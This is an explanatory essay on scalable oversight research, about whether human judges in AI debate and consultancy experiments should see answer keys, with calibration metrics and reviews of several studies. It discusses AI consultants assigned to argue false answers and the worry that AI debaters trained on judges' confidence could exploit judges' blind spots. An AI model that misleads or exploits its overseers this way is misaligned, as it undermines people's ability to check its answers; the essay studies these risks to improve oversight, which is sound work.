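# Should human judges in AI oversight studies be told the correct answers?

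## Human judges, answer keys and what calibration means

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better than its supervisor at the task. Much of the training of today's language models relies on human judgment. People compare a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the outputs they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. Samuel Bowman, in his talk slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described the goal as a method for using language models to "correctly answer factual questions no human could otherwise answer".

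Researchers have proposed several such methods and tested them on people. In a typical study, a person acting as the judge works through questions too hard to answer unaided, gets help or arguments from an AI (or from human experts playing the AI's part), then picks an answer and states their confidence in it. The judge stands in for a future overseer of AI. The researchers score the judge against an answer key, which contains the answers they treat as correct. A future overseer may have no such key, so anyone who runs a study has to decide whether and when the judge should see it.

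### Questions that judges cannot answer and researchers can score

A judge who could answer a question alone may ignore the AI, in which case the judge's accuracy does not measure how well the oversight method works. But if nobody can answer the question, the researchers cannot tell whether the method worked.

Sandwiching gets round this by using people with different levels of expertise. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The AI is better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. In an example Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only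 sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text, and clinicians then judge how well they did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures the effect of an oversight method by the gap between the model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision, and a good method leaves a small gap.

Bowman and colleagues replaced the live experts with two sets of multiple-choice questions that came with answers. MMLU has exam questions up to professional level, and QuALITY has reading-comprehension questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes each to answer. Working alone, participants got 57% of the MMLU questions and 49% of the QuALITY questions right. With a chat assistant they got 75% and 77%, while published estimates for experts were 90% and 93.5%. Participants therefore had room to improve with the assistant's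 help, and even then they scored below experts. This condition easily fails, though. In each group of five, one participant working alone did far better than the rest (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and also beat the model's best result. The researchers left both out of the figures above, because testing people who don't need the AI doesn't show whether it can be supervised.

Other studies create the gap by withholding information from the judge. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for instance, the experts had read the story and the judge had not. In his slides, Bowman recommends a third source of difficulty, the GPQA benchmark. People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry write its questions. A specialist in the same subfield can answer them, but a scientist from another field usually cannot, even with tens of minutes and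 access to Google.

An answer key can be ambiguous or wrong. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters, who had read the stories, rated about 10% of the answers marked correct as ambiguous and another 3% or so as probably or definitely wrong. A judge who sees the key after one of those questions gets misleading feedback.

### Debate and consultancy

The two most common protocols in this research differ in how many experts the judge hears. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable experts, human or AI, argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, which would give the expert defending the true answer an advantage.

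In consultancy, one expert argues for a single answer, and the judge questions that expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time. The setup is a deliberately bad case of ordinary human feedback on AI, because the judge hears from one persuasive source that knows more than the judge does, with no opponent to point out its omissions.

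As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, many people who use AI at work are also in this position, since they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. Their model is presumably not wrong half the time. Experimenters choose the even split between right and wrong answers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a version of consultancy without it, in which nobody forces the model to argue for a false answer.

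For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technical developments such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

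### When judges can see the key

Most studies have a practice phase, whose questions serve only to train the judges, and a study phase, whose results the researchers report. That gives five moments at which the answer can come out:

1. In the practice phase. Judges see the answers to practice questions, whatever happens later.
2. After each study judgment. The judge commits to an answer and a confidence, then learns at once whether the answer was right.
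3. After a block of study judgments, say twenty, for the whole block together.
4. At the end of the study, when the judge has nothing left to decide. This can satisfy curiosity, or explain a bonus payment, but it cannot change any judgment that the researchers report.
5. Never.

Researchers can combine the first of these with any of the middle three. Bowman and colleagues showed the answer after every question and called this a "compromise", and Michael and colleagues did the same after every debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, showed answers only in training, on easier questions. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate, so showing the answer afterward could not influence a later judgment.

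The timing of the answer key matters because it affects later judgments. A judge who sees the correct answer after each of 100 questions has already seen 99 answers when making the last judgment. If accuracy rises during the study, the rise could come from a better oversight method or from this feedback, and the study's average accuracy combines the two effects.

Studies can vary the kind of feedback judges get as well as its timing. Outcome feedback tells a judge whether a given answer was right, for example that they chose B when the answer was A. Calibration feedback compares a judge's stated confidence with their actual accuracy over many questions. It might tell a judge that they gave 90% confidence to twenty answers and got fourteen of them right. Researchers need an answer key for both kinds. But calibration feedback need not reveal the answer to any single question, so a judge can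 learn much less from it about the subject matter or about which kinds of claim from the AI to believe.

Outcome feedback on a single question gives judges little information about whether their confidence is accurate. Even a perfectly calibrated judge will be wrong on one in ten of the answers given at 90% confidence, so judges would have to tally their results over many questions to detect a problem. In training, Khan and colleagues gave their judges both kinds of feedback, the correct answer after each question and an overall score that depended on confidence. Many judges mistakenly thought they could raise the score by claiming maximum confidence every time, so the researchers replaced it with a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

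### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures matter in oversight because people use them to decide how much weight to put on a judgment. Two separate qualities make them useful.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A judge is well calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, answers given 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. One measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from a judge has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

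A judge can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Someone who is right 70% of the time and says "70%" on every question is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong.

For the formulas, suppose a judge answers $N$ two-choice questions. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in the chosen answer to question $i$, written as a probability, and let $o_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy:

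$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}o_i$$

A negative result means underconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Some authors add up the squared distances for both answer options, which doubles every figure, so it pays to check before comparing two papers. The logarithmic score is the average logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, which is $c_i$ if the judge chose correctly and $1-c_i$ if not:

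$$\text{Log score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i^{*},\qquad p_i^{*}=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{if } o_i=1\\ 1-c_i & \text{if } o_i=0\end{cases}$$

Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. A judge who says 50% every time gets −1, and one who is completely confident in a wrong answer gets minus infinity. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by this score, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument the judge requested.

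Both are proper scoring rules: on average, people do best under them by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. For the Brier score this takes one line to check. If a judge believes an answer has probability $p$ of being right and reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when $q=p$. Some plausible scoring rules do not reward reporting $p$. Suppose a judge earned $q$ points for a right answer and $1-q$ for a wrong one. Then a judge who thought an answer even slightly more likely to be right than wrong would do best to claim 100%. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues mistakenly adopted this strategy, even though their scoring rule was proper.

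### Ten answers at 90%

Take a judge who gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and gets seven right. Average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 70%, so overconfidence is 20 points. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$ to the Brier total and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$. The mean is

$$\frac{7\times0.01+3\times0.81}{10}=0.25$$

If the judge had given the same answers with 70% confidence each time, the mean would have been $(7\times0.09+3\times0.49)/10=0.21$. A judge who said 50% throughout, and so claimed to know nothing, would also have scored 0.25. Under the Brier score, then, this much overconfidence cancels the benefit of being right 70% of the time, and under the logarithmic score the judge at 90% does worse than the one at 50%.

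The table adds a fourth judge, who also gets seven out of ten answers right. This judge is 100% confident in four answers, all of which are right, and 50% confident in the other six, three of which are right.

| Stated confidence (seven of ten right in every case) | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | +20 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
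| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.88 |
| 50% on all ten | −20 points | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 100% on four, 50% on six | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.60 |

The fourth judge is no more accurate than the others and no better calibrated than the second, yet has much the best scores, and the difference is all discrimination. In general, if $n_k$ answers have confidence $c_k$, if a share $a_k$ of those are right, and if overall accuracy is $a$, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

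$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first part measures miscalibration. The second rewards a judge for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The third depends only on how often the judge is right. For the judge at 90%, the parts are 0.04, 0 and 0.21.

Because of this split, a judge whose accuracy rose would get a better Brier score even if their calibration did not improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy, and it presents both as changes in calibration. They may be, but the paper's calibration plots are more direct evidence. They show accuracy against confidence, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal and overconfidence lies below it. After consultancy, the judges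 were significantly overconfident when their confidence was high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a plot to one number. The researcher sorts answers into $K$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence $\bar c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k-\bar c_k\rvert$$

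Calibration error ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The result also depends on how the bins are chosen and weighted. Michael and colleagues used bins 10 points wide. Bowman and colleagues used five bins, one for each option on their confidence scale, and seem to have averaged the gaps without weights, so that a nearly empty bin counted as much as a full one. When working with the assistant on MMLU, their participants averaged 80% confidence and 75% accuracy, which is about 5 points of overconfidence, but their calibration error was 12.

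These measures are not very informative about one person who has given only a handful of answers. A perfectly calibrated judge who says 90% ten times will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the judge in the example might have been unlucky. The measures also assume that a confidence figure is a probability. Carro and colleagues asked for a rating from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident", and on a question with two options a rating of 30 can hardly mean a 30% chance that the chosen answer is right. Such ratings can still show discrimination. In the pooled debate data, accuracy was 61.3% over all judgments, 74.0% among those with a rating of at least 75, and 75.0% among those with a rating of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgments had a rating that high.

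### Three positions on showing the key

Bowman and colleagues want non-experts eventually to supervise AI correctly "on the first attempt, with no grounded feedback", but they showed their own participants every answer. Researchers can resolve this tension in three ways. They can show judges the answers throughout, on the view that judges need to learn when they were wrong in order to find good strategies and know how far to trust their own confidence. They can show answers only in practice, as Bowman's slides propose for a judge who gets feedback "in a training domain", so that judges are trained but the reported results come from people working without the answers. Or they can never show them, on the view that an overseer of superhuman AI may have no answer key even for practice, so a study that supplies one may measure a skill the overseer could not have learned.

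## The case for showing the answer after every judgment

Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate because they wanted to know how well debate works when everyone involved is good at it, and they had only a few hundred sessions to find out. A judge who learns straight away that the more persuasive debater was lying can change tactics before the next session. Without that feedback, the judge may repeat the mistake for months, and then the researchers cannot tell whether low accuracy comes from the judge's inexperience or from a flaw in debate.

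### Measuring debate at its best

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's argument for debate applies only to strong players. A debater who lies against a capable opponent should lose, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. The theory could still be right even if an unskilled opponent lets a lie pass and an inexperienced judge believes it.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Debate has three players, a judge who wants to identify the correct answer and two debaters who each want the judge to believe theirs, so each player's best strategy depends on what the other two do. If judges start to punish every lie they catch, for example, dishonest debaters do better by leaving evidence out than by inventing it. Judges respond by asking what a debater has left out, honest debaters learn to volunteer it, and the adjustments continue until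 nobody gains from another one. If a study ends before then, its judges may be more or less accurate than they would be at equilibrium.

Judges can hardly adjust unless they find out when they were wrong. The original debate proposal had judges vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because even good human debaters make honest mistakes, such as misreading the story. They asked judges only for the probability that each answer was the one marked correct, and left them to work out how much a false statement or a dodged question reveals about who is right. Judges came to rule strongly against debaters caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because some debaters arguing for the correct answer had misread part of the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would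 help. To learn how often that happens, a judge needs experience of debates where the answer was revealed afterwards.

The other constraint was data. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, so the researchers could not wait for strategies to settle over thousands of games. They explain in a footnote that they used immediate feedback to get as close as they practically could to the equilibrium between human players in a limited number of sessions. They also concede there that such feedback "will not necessarily be available" once a debate system is deployed, or when AI debaters and judges train against each other.

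The researchers do not assume that future overseers will see the answers. They worry that a test with poorly practised judges would understate what debate can do. A critic can reply that if good judging depends on constant correction, overseers without answers will never reach the accuracy measured with feedback. Who is right depends on whether judges keep their skill once they stop seeing the answers, which Michael and colleagues did not test.

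### Nineteen people and 413 sessions

The 19 participants both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal reasoning. From February to August 2023, they argued over hard questions about science fiction stories. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story. Since the judges had not read the stories, they started 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

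After the judge stated these starting probabilities, the two debaters wrote opening statements at the same time. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, and the interface highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions, stated new probabilities, and either continued or ended the session. In consultancy, the single expert had twice the space. As soon as the judge ended the session, everyone saw the correct answer and filled in a questionnaire about the session.

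The researchers scored judges by the logarithmic rule and kept the penalty for each extra round low, at 0.05. By their calculation, a judge at 90% confidence would gain from another round even if it raised that confidence by only two percentage points. While deciding, judges could see on screen the score they would get if each answer were correct. One leaderboard ranked judges by average score, and two others ranked debaters, one for arguing for correct answers and one for arguing for incorrect ones. Everyone earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so a high place on the leaderboard was the only reward the researchers offered for judging well.

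The judges also got coaching. The group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, once everyone had finished with the stories involved. They concluded, for example, that a judge facing a consultant should ask for a lot of evidence and for longer versions of particular quotations. The judge should also propose a rival account of the story, because the consultant would then try harder to disprove it and might expose a lie. They warned each other not to trust an expert merely for being responsive. Dishonest consultants got advice too. They could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or go along with the judge's requests if the judge grew suspicious. Coaching the liars makes sense if the aim is to approach best play, since judges who face only clumsy liars will seem better than they are.

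| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Mean rounds | Mean score (with turn penalty) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were right more often in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and they needed fewer rounds. The better half of the judges got at least 90% in human debates, close to the 92.5% or so that the researchers estimated a perfect judge would get, given that the answer key was sometimes ambiguous or wrong. When GPT-4 was the expert, the researchers detected no difference between debate and consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong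 answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

Human debate also had the lowest calibration error, 0.11 compared with 0.17 for human consultancy. But in all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultancies were still overconfident.

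The logarithmic scores give an idea of how much this hurt the judges' results. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and in three of the four conditions the average judge did worse than that. In human consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time. If they had given the same answers with 74% confidence every time, they would have averaged about −0.83. They actually averaged −1.24, and the turn penalty explains at most 0.2 of the shortfall. In human debate, 84% confidence every time would have averaged −0.63, while the actual average was −0.89, including a penalty of about 0.1. Nobody knew these accuracy figures in advance. Still, the judges had seen the answer after every session and had a leaderboard that penalized overconfidence, and their varying confidence figures scored worse than a single well-chosen number would have.

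This persistence is less surprising given how little feedback each person got, since 413 sessions across 19 people is only about 22 each. A judge who is right only 88% of the time when 95% confident has about a two-in-three chance of making at most one mistake in ten such answers, which looks just like good calibration.

### The missing comparison

Every judge saw the answers, so nobody knows how much of the 84% is due to seeing them. Practice alone might have produced the same result, as might the group reviews or the judges' own work as debaters, which taught them how people defend a false answer.

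Withholding feedback from half of the 154 human debates would have revealed only a very large effect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if accuracy without feedback had been about 20 points lower. Feedback might well improve accuracy by five points, and a study several times this size would still probably miss an effect that small.

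Feedback also complicates the comparison that the study did make. Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023 and the AI experts in July, when the participants already had plenty of experience with human debates. That experience may have made them better judges in general, in which case the consultancies had the better-trained judges and debate's true advantage is larger than ten points. Or it may have made them better only at judging debates, in which case part of debate's advantage may come from practice. The coaching could also have skewed the comparison, since most of the group reviews dealt with consultancy and AI experts. The gap between human debate and human consultancy stayed significant, though only just (p = 0.0487), when the researchers controlled for who was judging, but that control does not adjust for how many answers a judge had seen by then.

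A rough comparison with another study gives some reason to doubt that judges need every answer. The judges who saw the answers throughout were overconfident. Khan and colleagues showed their human judges answers only in training, and Julian Michael described those judges in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* as reasonably calibrated, or at least not overconfident. But they also judged AI debaters and had played a calibration game, so the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of feedback.

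Michael and colleagues call for more feedback in future work. They would recruit skilled judges with no special knowledge of the subject, give them "calibration training and continuous feedback", and have them judge debates on many kinds of question with known answers. Researchers would use these judgments to train an AI judge, and AI debaters would then learn by arguing in front of it while people kept checking the AI judge on new subjects. The AI judge could also learn to imitate people on subjects with no answer key, so the feedback would serve to prepare people for judgments that nobody can score. Michael and colleagues say experiments would have to verify that human judgments remain robust and calibrated on those subjects.

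In the same talk, given when models were still poor debaters and judges, Michael also expected debate to need "a lot of humans in the loop" and as much investment as companies already put into training on human preferences. If so, it matters whether people keep judging and stay careful.

### Effort and accuracy

A second argument for showing answers is that it may keep judges motivated. Judging hard questions is tiring, and people who never learn whether they were right may stop trying or quit. Feedback could change how hard judges work on each question, whether they come back for the next session, and how accurate they are, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. Average accuracy can rise because weaker judges quit, even if nobody improves. Suppose ten judges are right 60% of the time and another ten 80% of the time, an average of 70%. If six of the weaker judges and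 two of the stronger ones quit, the remaining twelve average 73%.

The largest body of evidence measures performance without separating effort from skill. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put the average person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. If the effects follow a bell curve, an average of 0.41 with a third of effects below zero implies a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than twice the average. It is therefore reasonable to expect feedback to help in a new setting, but there is a substantial chance that it will do harm.

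Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explains the spread. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by directing attention, and that it helps less as attention moves from the task to the self. By that account, telling a judge that the answer was B is more useful than telling them that they rank fourteenth out of nineteen. Michael and colleagues told their judges both the correct answers and their rankings.

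Those judges still sometimes decided too early. In 25% of the human debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round, and in another 8% they had stopped immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could answer the new reasoning. These percentages describe only about two dozen mistakes. The researchers had set the turn penalty so that judges would usually benefit from continuing, but they suspected they had not accounted for the time and effort of another round. They suggested requiring judges to wait another round or rewarding correct answers more strongly.

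Researchers can separate effort from learning by taking the feedback away. People may try harder when they know they will find out how they did, but this effect should vanish once they know they won't, while what they have learned should last. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, used this test on people recruited online. Each person saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and forecast the next year's figure. One group (46 people after excluding outliers) learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts and got no feedback on the last ten. The other group (41 people) never got any.

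People tend to overestimate inflation, and feedback nearly halved the overestimate, from 0.39 percentage points to 0.20. Most of the improvement remained in the second ten forecasts, after feedback stopped (0.37 against 0.24), so Niu and Harvey attribute it to learning. But feedback did not make the forecasts more accurate overall. The average absolute error in the first half was 0.89 with feedback and 0.88 without, because the forecasts of people who saw the true figures were also more scattered. The second half is a flawed test of whether feedback increased effort, because everyone then earned a bonus for good forecasts, which could have replaced any motivation lost when feedback stopped. However, feedback did not reduce the overall error in the first half either, when there was no bonus.

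Feedback might reduce effort. Niu and Harvey cite Schmidt and Bjork, who argued in 1992 from experiments on movement skills that people work harder when they get feedback less often, because the task is then more difficult. An oversight judge who knows that the answer will appear in a minute may likewise feel less need to work it out.

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports a larger test with a simpler task. Across two experiments, 518 adults did a perceptual task, and about half of them got feedback after every trial. Even after seven days of training, the feedback group was no better at telling the stimuli apart. But its members made better use of the abilities they had, becoming less biased towards one response and better calibrated.

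This result fits Michael and colleagues' reason for showing answers, which was to help judges adjust their strategy. It gives little support to the argument that feedback motivates judges. Perception depends on attention, so if feedback had made people try much harder for a week, they would probably have become better at the task. The comparison with debate is loose, though, because a perceptual judgment takes moments, while a session in the debate study ran to about a thousand words. Judges also have far more room for strategy when they can choose what to ask and when to stop.

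### Whether people come back

To study whether feedback keeps people working, researchers have mainly told workers how they rank rather than shown them the correct answers. The experiment closest to an online judging study is Barankay's *Rankings and Social Tournaments* (2011). He hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to answer four questions about each of a series of photographs of walls and pavements. He paid them five cents per photograph regardless of accuracy, and told them so.

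He first advertised two jobs that were identical except that the title of one promised feedback on the worker's rank in accuracy. Only 76 people chose that job, while 254 chose the other. When he surveyed the workers later, about three quarters agreed that they wanted to know how they ranked, but their answers had almost no correlation with the job they had picked (0.03). Asking judges whether they would like feedback may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they would choose it.

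Barankay then invited 284 of the workers to come back for more of the same work. For half of them, chosen at random, a line in the email invitation also told them how their accuracy ranked against that of others. Of the 142 who did not learn their rank, 88 returned (62%). Of the 142 who did, 59 returned (42%), and they completed an average of 15.3 photographs each, against 19.6 for the others. This difference in photographs per worker is harder to interpret than the difference in return rates, because it compares only workers who chose to return. Counting everyone invited avoids the problem. The workers who learned their rank completed about 900 photographs in total and the others about 1,700, so telling workers their rank roughly halved the amount of work done.

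Bad news might explain this, since someone who learns that they are poor at a task has reason to look for another. Barankay found no significant reduction in the return rate of workers who had made the top ten, but their reaction did not differ significantly from that of the other workers, so it is unclear from the data whether only the weaker workers left.

The evidence from ordinary workplaces conflicts. In *Tournaments Without Prizes*, Blanes i Vidal and Nossol studied a firm that paid by the piece and began to show workers how they ranked in pay and productivity. Productivity rose substantially and stayed higher. But the firm did not introduce the change at random, and Barankay points out that studies of this kind lack a control group from the same period. In *Rank Incentives*, he reports a three-year randomised trial with salespeople who earned commission on their own sales and had all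 known their rank beforehand. When he stopped telling some of them their rank, their sales rose by 11%. In the laboratory, however, Charness and colleagues found that people worked better when they knew their rank.

These results give researchers a reason to leave the leaderboard out of an oversight study, particularly when the judges are anonymous online workers on flat pay, who have other tasks to choose from and no colleagues to impress. The debaters at New York University knew each other, met about once a week and liked to compete, so a ranking may have spurred them on. No experiment has tested whether they would have kept judging without being shown the answers. Such a test would need some care, because judges can work out the answer from their own scores. After a judgment at 90% confidence, the logarithmic score is −0.15 if the judge was right and −3.32 if not, so a judge who watches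 their average after each session can tell which it was.

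## The case for withholding answers once the study begins

Michael and colleagues wanted to measure debate at its best, so they gave their judges every answer. Khan and colleagues asked whether debate works when nobody can check the judge's answers, because they expect AI systems to surpass the experts who write answer keys. Showing the answers throughout would have removed the difficulty they wanted to study. Their judges saw the correct answers to 24 easy practice questions, but to none of the questions they judged over the next ten weeks or so.

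### Answers to easy questions only

An AI developer can use a study's accuracy figure to predict how often its own judges will be right, but only if the judges in the study had roughly the help that the developer's judges will have. The developer can write an answer key for questions that people can already check and use it to train its judges. It generally cannot do this for the questions that call for oversight, since anyone who had the key could mark the AI's answers directly and would not need a judge. A study imitates this position most closely by showing judges the answers to easy questions and then having them work on hard ones without answers. Khan and colleagues give this as their reason for withholding answers, saying they want oversight methods that "generalise from easy labelled data to hard unlabelled data", where labelled data are questions with known answers. Bowman proposed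 the same arrangement.

Showing judges the answers during the study could also hide a weakness in their judgment. Bowman ends his slides by asking whether human judging has blind spots that training cannot remove. For instance, people might tend to believe whichever debater quotes more. Judges who saw the answers might notice and drop this habit after a few dozen questions, so the study would find good accuracy, while overseers without answers might keep it for years. In Bowman's plan, the AI debaters train on the judge's confidence, so they would have the incentive and time to exploit the habit.

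Another, more ordinary reason Khan and colleagues give for withholding feedback is to reduce learning effects. Each of their judges worked with both debate and consultancy. A judge who learned after each consultancy whether the consultant had lied would bring that experience to the next session. The researchers would then have had trouble separating the quality of each protocol from the order in which judges used it, a problem Michael and colleagues had.

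### How Khan and colleagues trained and chose their judges

The researchers hired 30 workers who spoke fluent English and reasoned well, paying them $35 an hour. They found the workers through Pareto, a firm that recruits annotators by referral. The workers judged debates and consultancies, each in a static and an interactive form. Judges read a finished transcript in the static form and could comment or ask questions between rounds in the interactive form. Every session had three rounds and at most 900 words, and GPT-4-class models played all the experts in the main study.

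In the first week, each worker answered 24 questions, six of each kind, and saw the correct answer after every one. These questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the magazine *Slate*. In the second week, each worker answered another 24 questions and never saw the correct answers. These were about science fiction stories and came from the hard part of QuALITY. Fewer than half of the annotators who had 45 seconds with the story had answered them correctly, while everyone with unlimited time had.

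The researchers chose which workers to keep without using the answer key. Ranking workers by accuracy would have let the answers to the hard questions influence the study. A developer without those answers could not pick its best judges that way, so the study would have overstated the results the developer could expect. The researchers instead scored each worker on how often they agreed with the consensus of the other workers and on the quality of the written explanations required with every verdict. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone whose explanations they rated as low quality, which left 21 of the 30 workers. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so the explanations can have removed only one or two workers whom the agreement score had not.

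Agreement can stand in for accuracy under a condition that is easy to state. Suppose a worker is right with probability $p$ on two-choice questions, the consensus is right with probability $c$, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$pc+(1-p)(1-c)=(1-c)+(2c-1)\,p$$

If the consensus is right 95% of the time, a worker who is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 86% of questions, and one who is right 70% of the time will agree on 68%. Ranking workers by agreement then gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. If the consensus is right only half the time, everyone agrees with it equally often, and the ranking doesn't reflect accuracy. If it is right less than half the time, the order reverses, and removing the workers who agree least would remove the best judges. That could happen on questions where most people are persuaded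 by the same false argument.

Khan and colleagues had some protection against this. The models generated a new transcript for each judge, even for the same question and protocol, so a single misleading argument could not fool everyone. After choosing the 21 judges, the researchers checked accuracy against the answer key and found that it ranked the workers in much the same order as agreement did. A developer could run that check only on its easy questions, where the consensus is least likely to be wrong.

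The answer key did influence the study indirectly. Before the main study, the judges spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments, each with new questions, while the researchers adjusted prompts, word limits and models. The researchers, but not the judges, could compare the verdicts with the key between rounds.

### The score that judges misread

In the practice week, workers saw a score that followed the quadratic rule, the same idea as the Brier score. Many misread it as a reason to claim maximum confidence every time.

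Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a report of 60% scores 0.16 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. A report of 95% scores 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, or 0.36 on average. The 95% report is worse on average but better on about six questions out of ten. A judge who looks at the score one question at a time will therefore usually find that a bolder report would have done better, and could understandably mistake overconfidence for the better policy.

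After the second week, the researchers took the score off the screen. They told the judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence and paid them to play the Metaculus calibration game for one to two hours. The game let judges practise matching their confidence to their accuracy without learning anything about the stories, the AI debaters or the hard questions. A developer with no answer key could train its judges the same way. But all 21 judges played the game, so the study cannot show how much it helped.

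### Twelve per cent and twenty-two per cent

For the main study, each judge received 47 new questions and had four weeks to finish them. Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time. Debate accuracy was the same in static sessions and in interactive ones, where the judge could take part. Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy in both formats (p = 0.001 for static sessions and p = 0.048 for interactive ones).

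Revealing the correct answers to these judges would have lowered their error rate in debate by perhaps two or three percentage points. The researchers read the transcript for each of the 161 wrong verdicts and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Mistakes by the judge, such as inattention, faulty logic, a false hunch or an accidental click, contributed to at most 36%. If feedback had eliminated all of these mistakes, the error rate would have fallen from 12% to about 8%, but in practice it would have eliminated only some of them.

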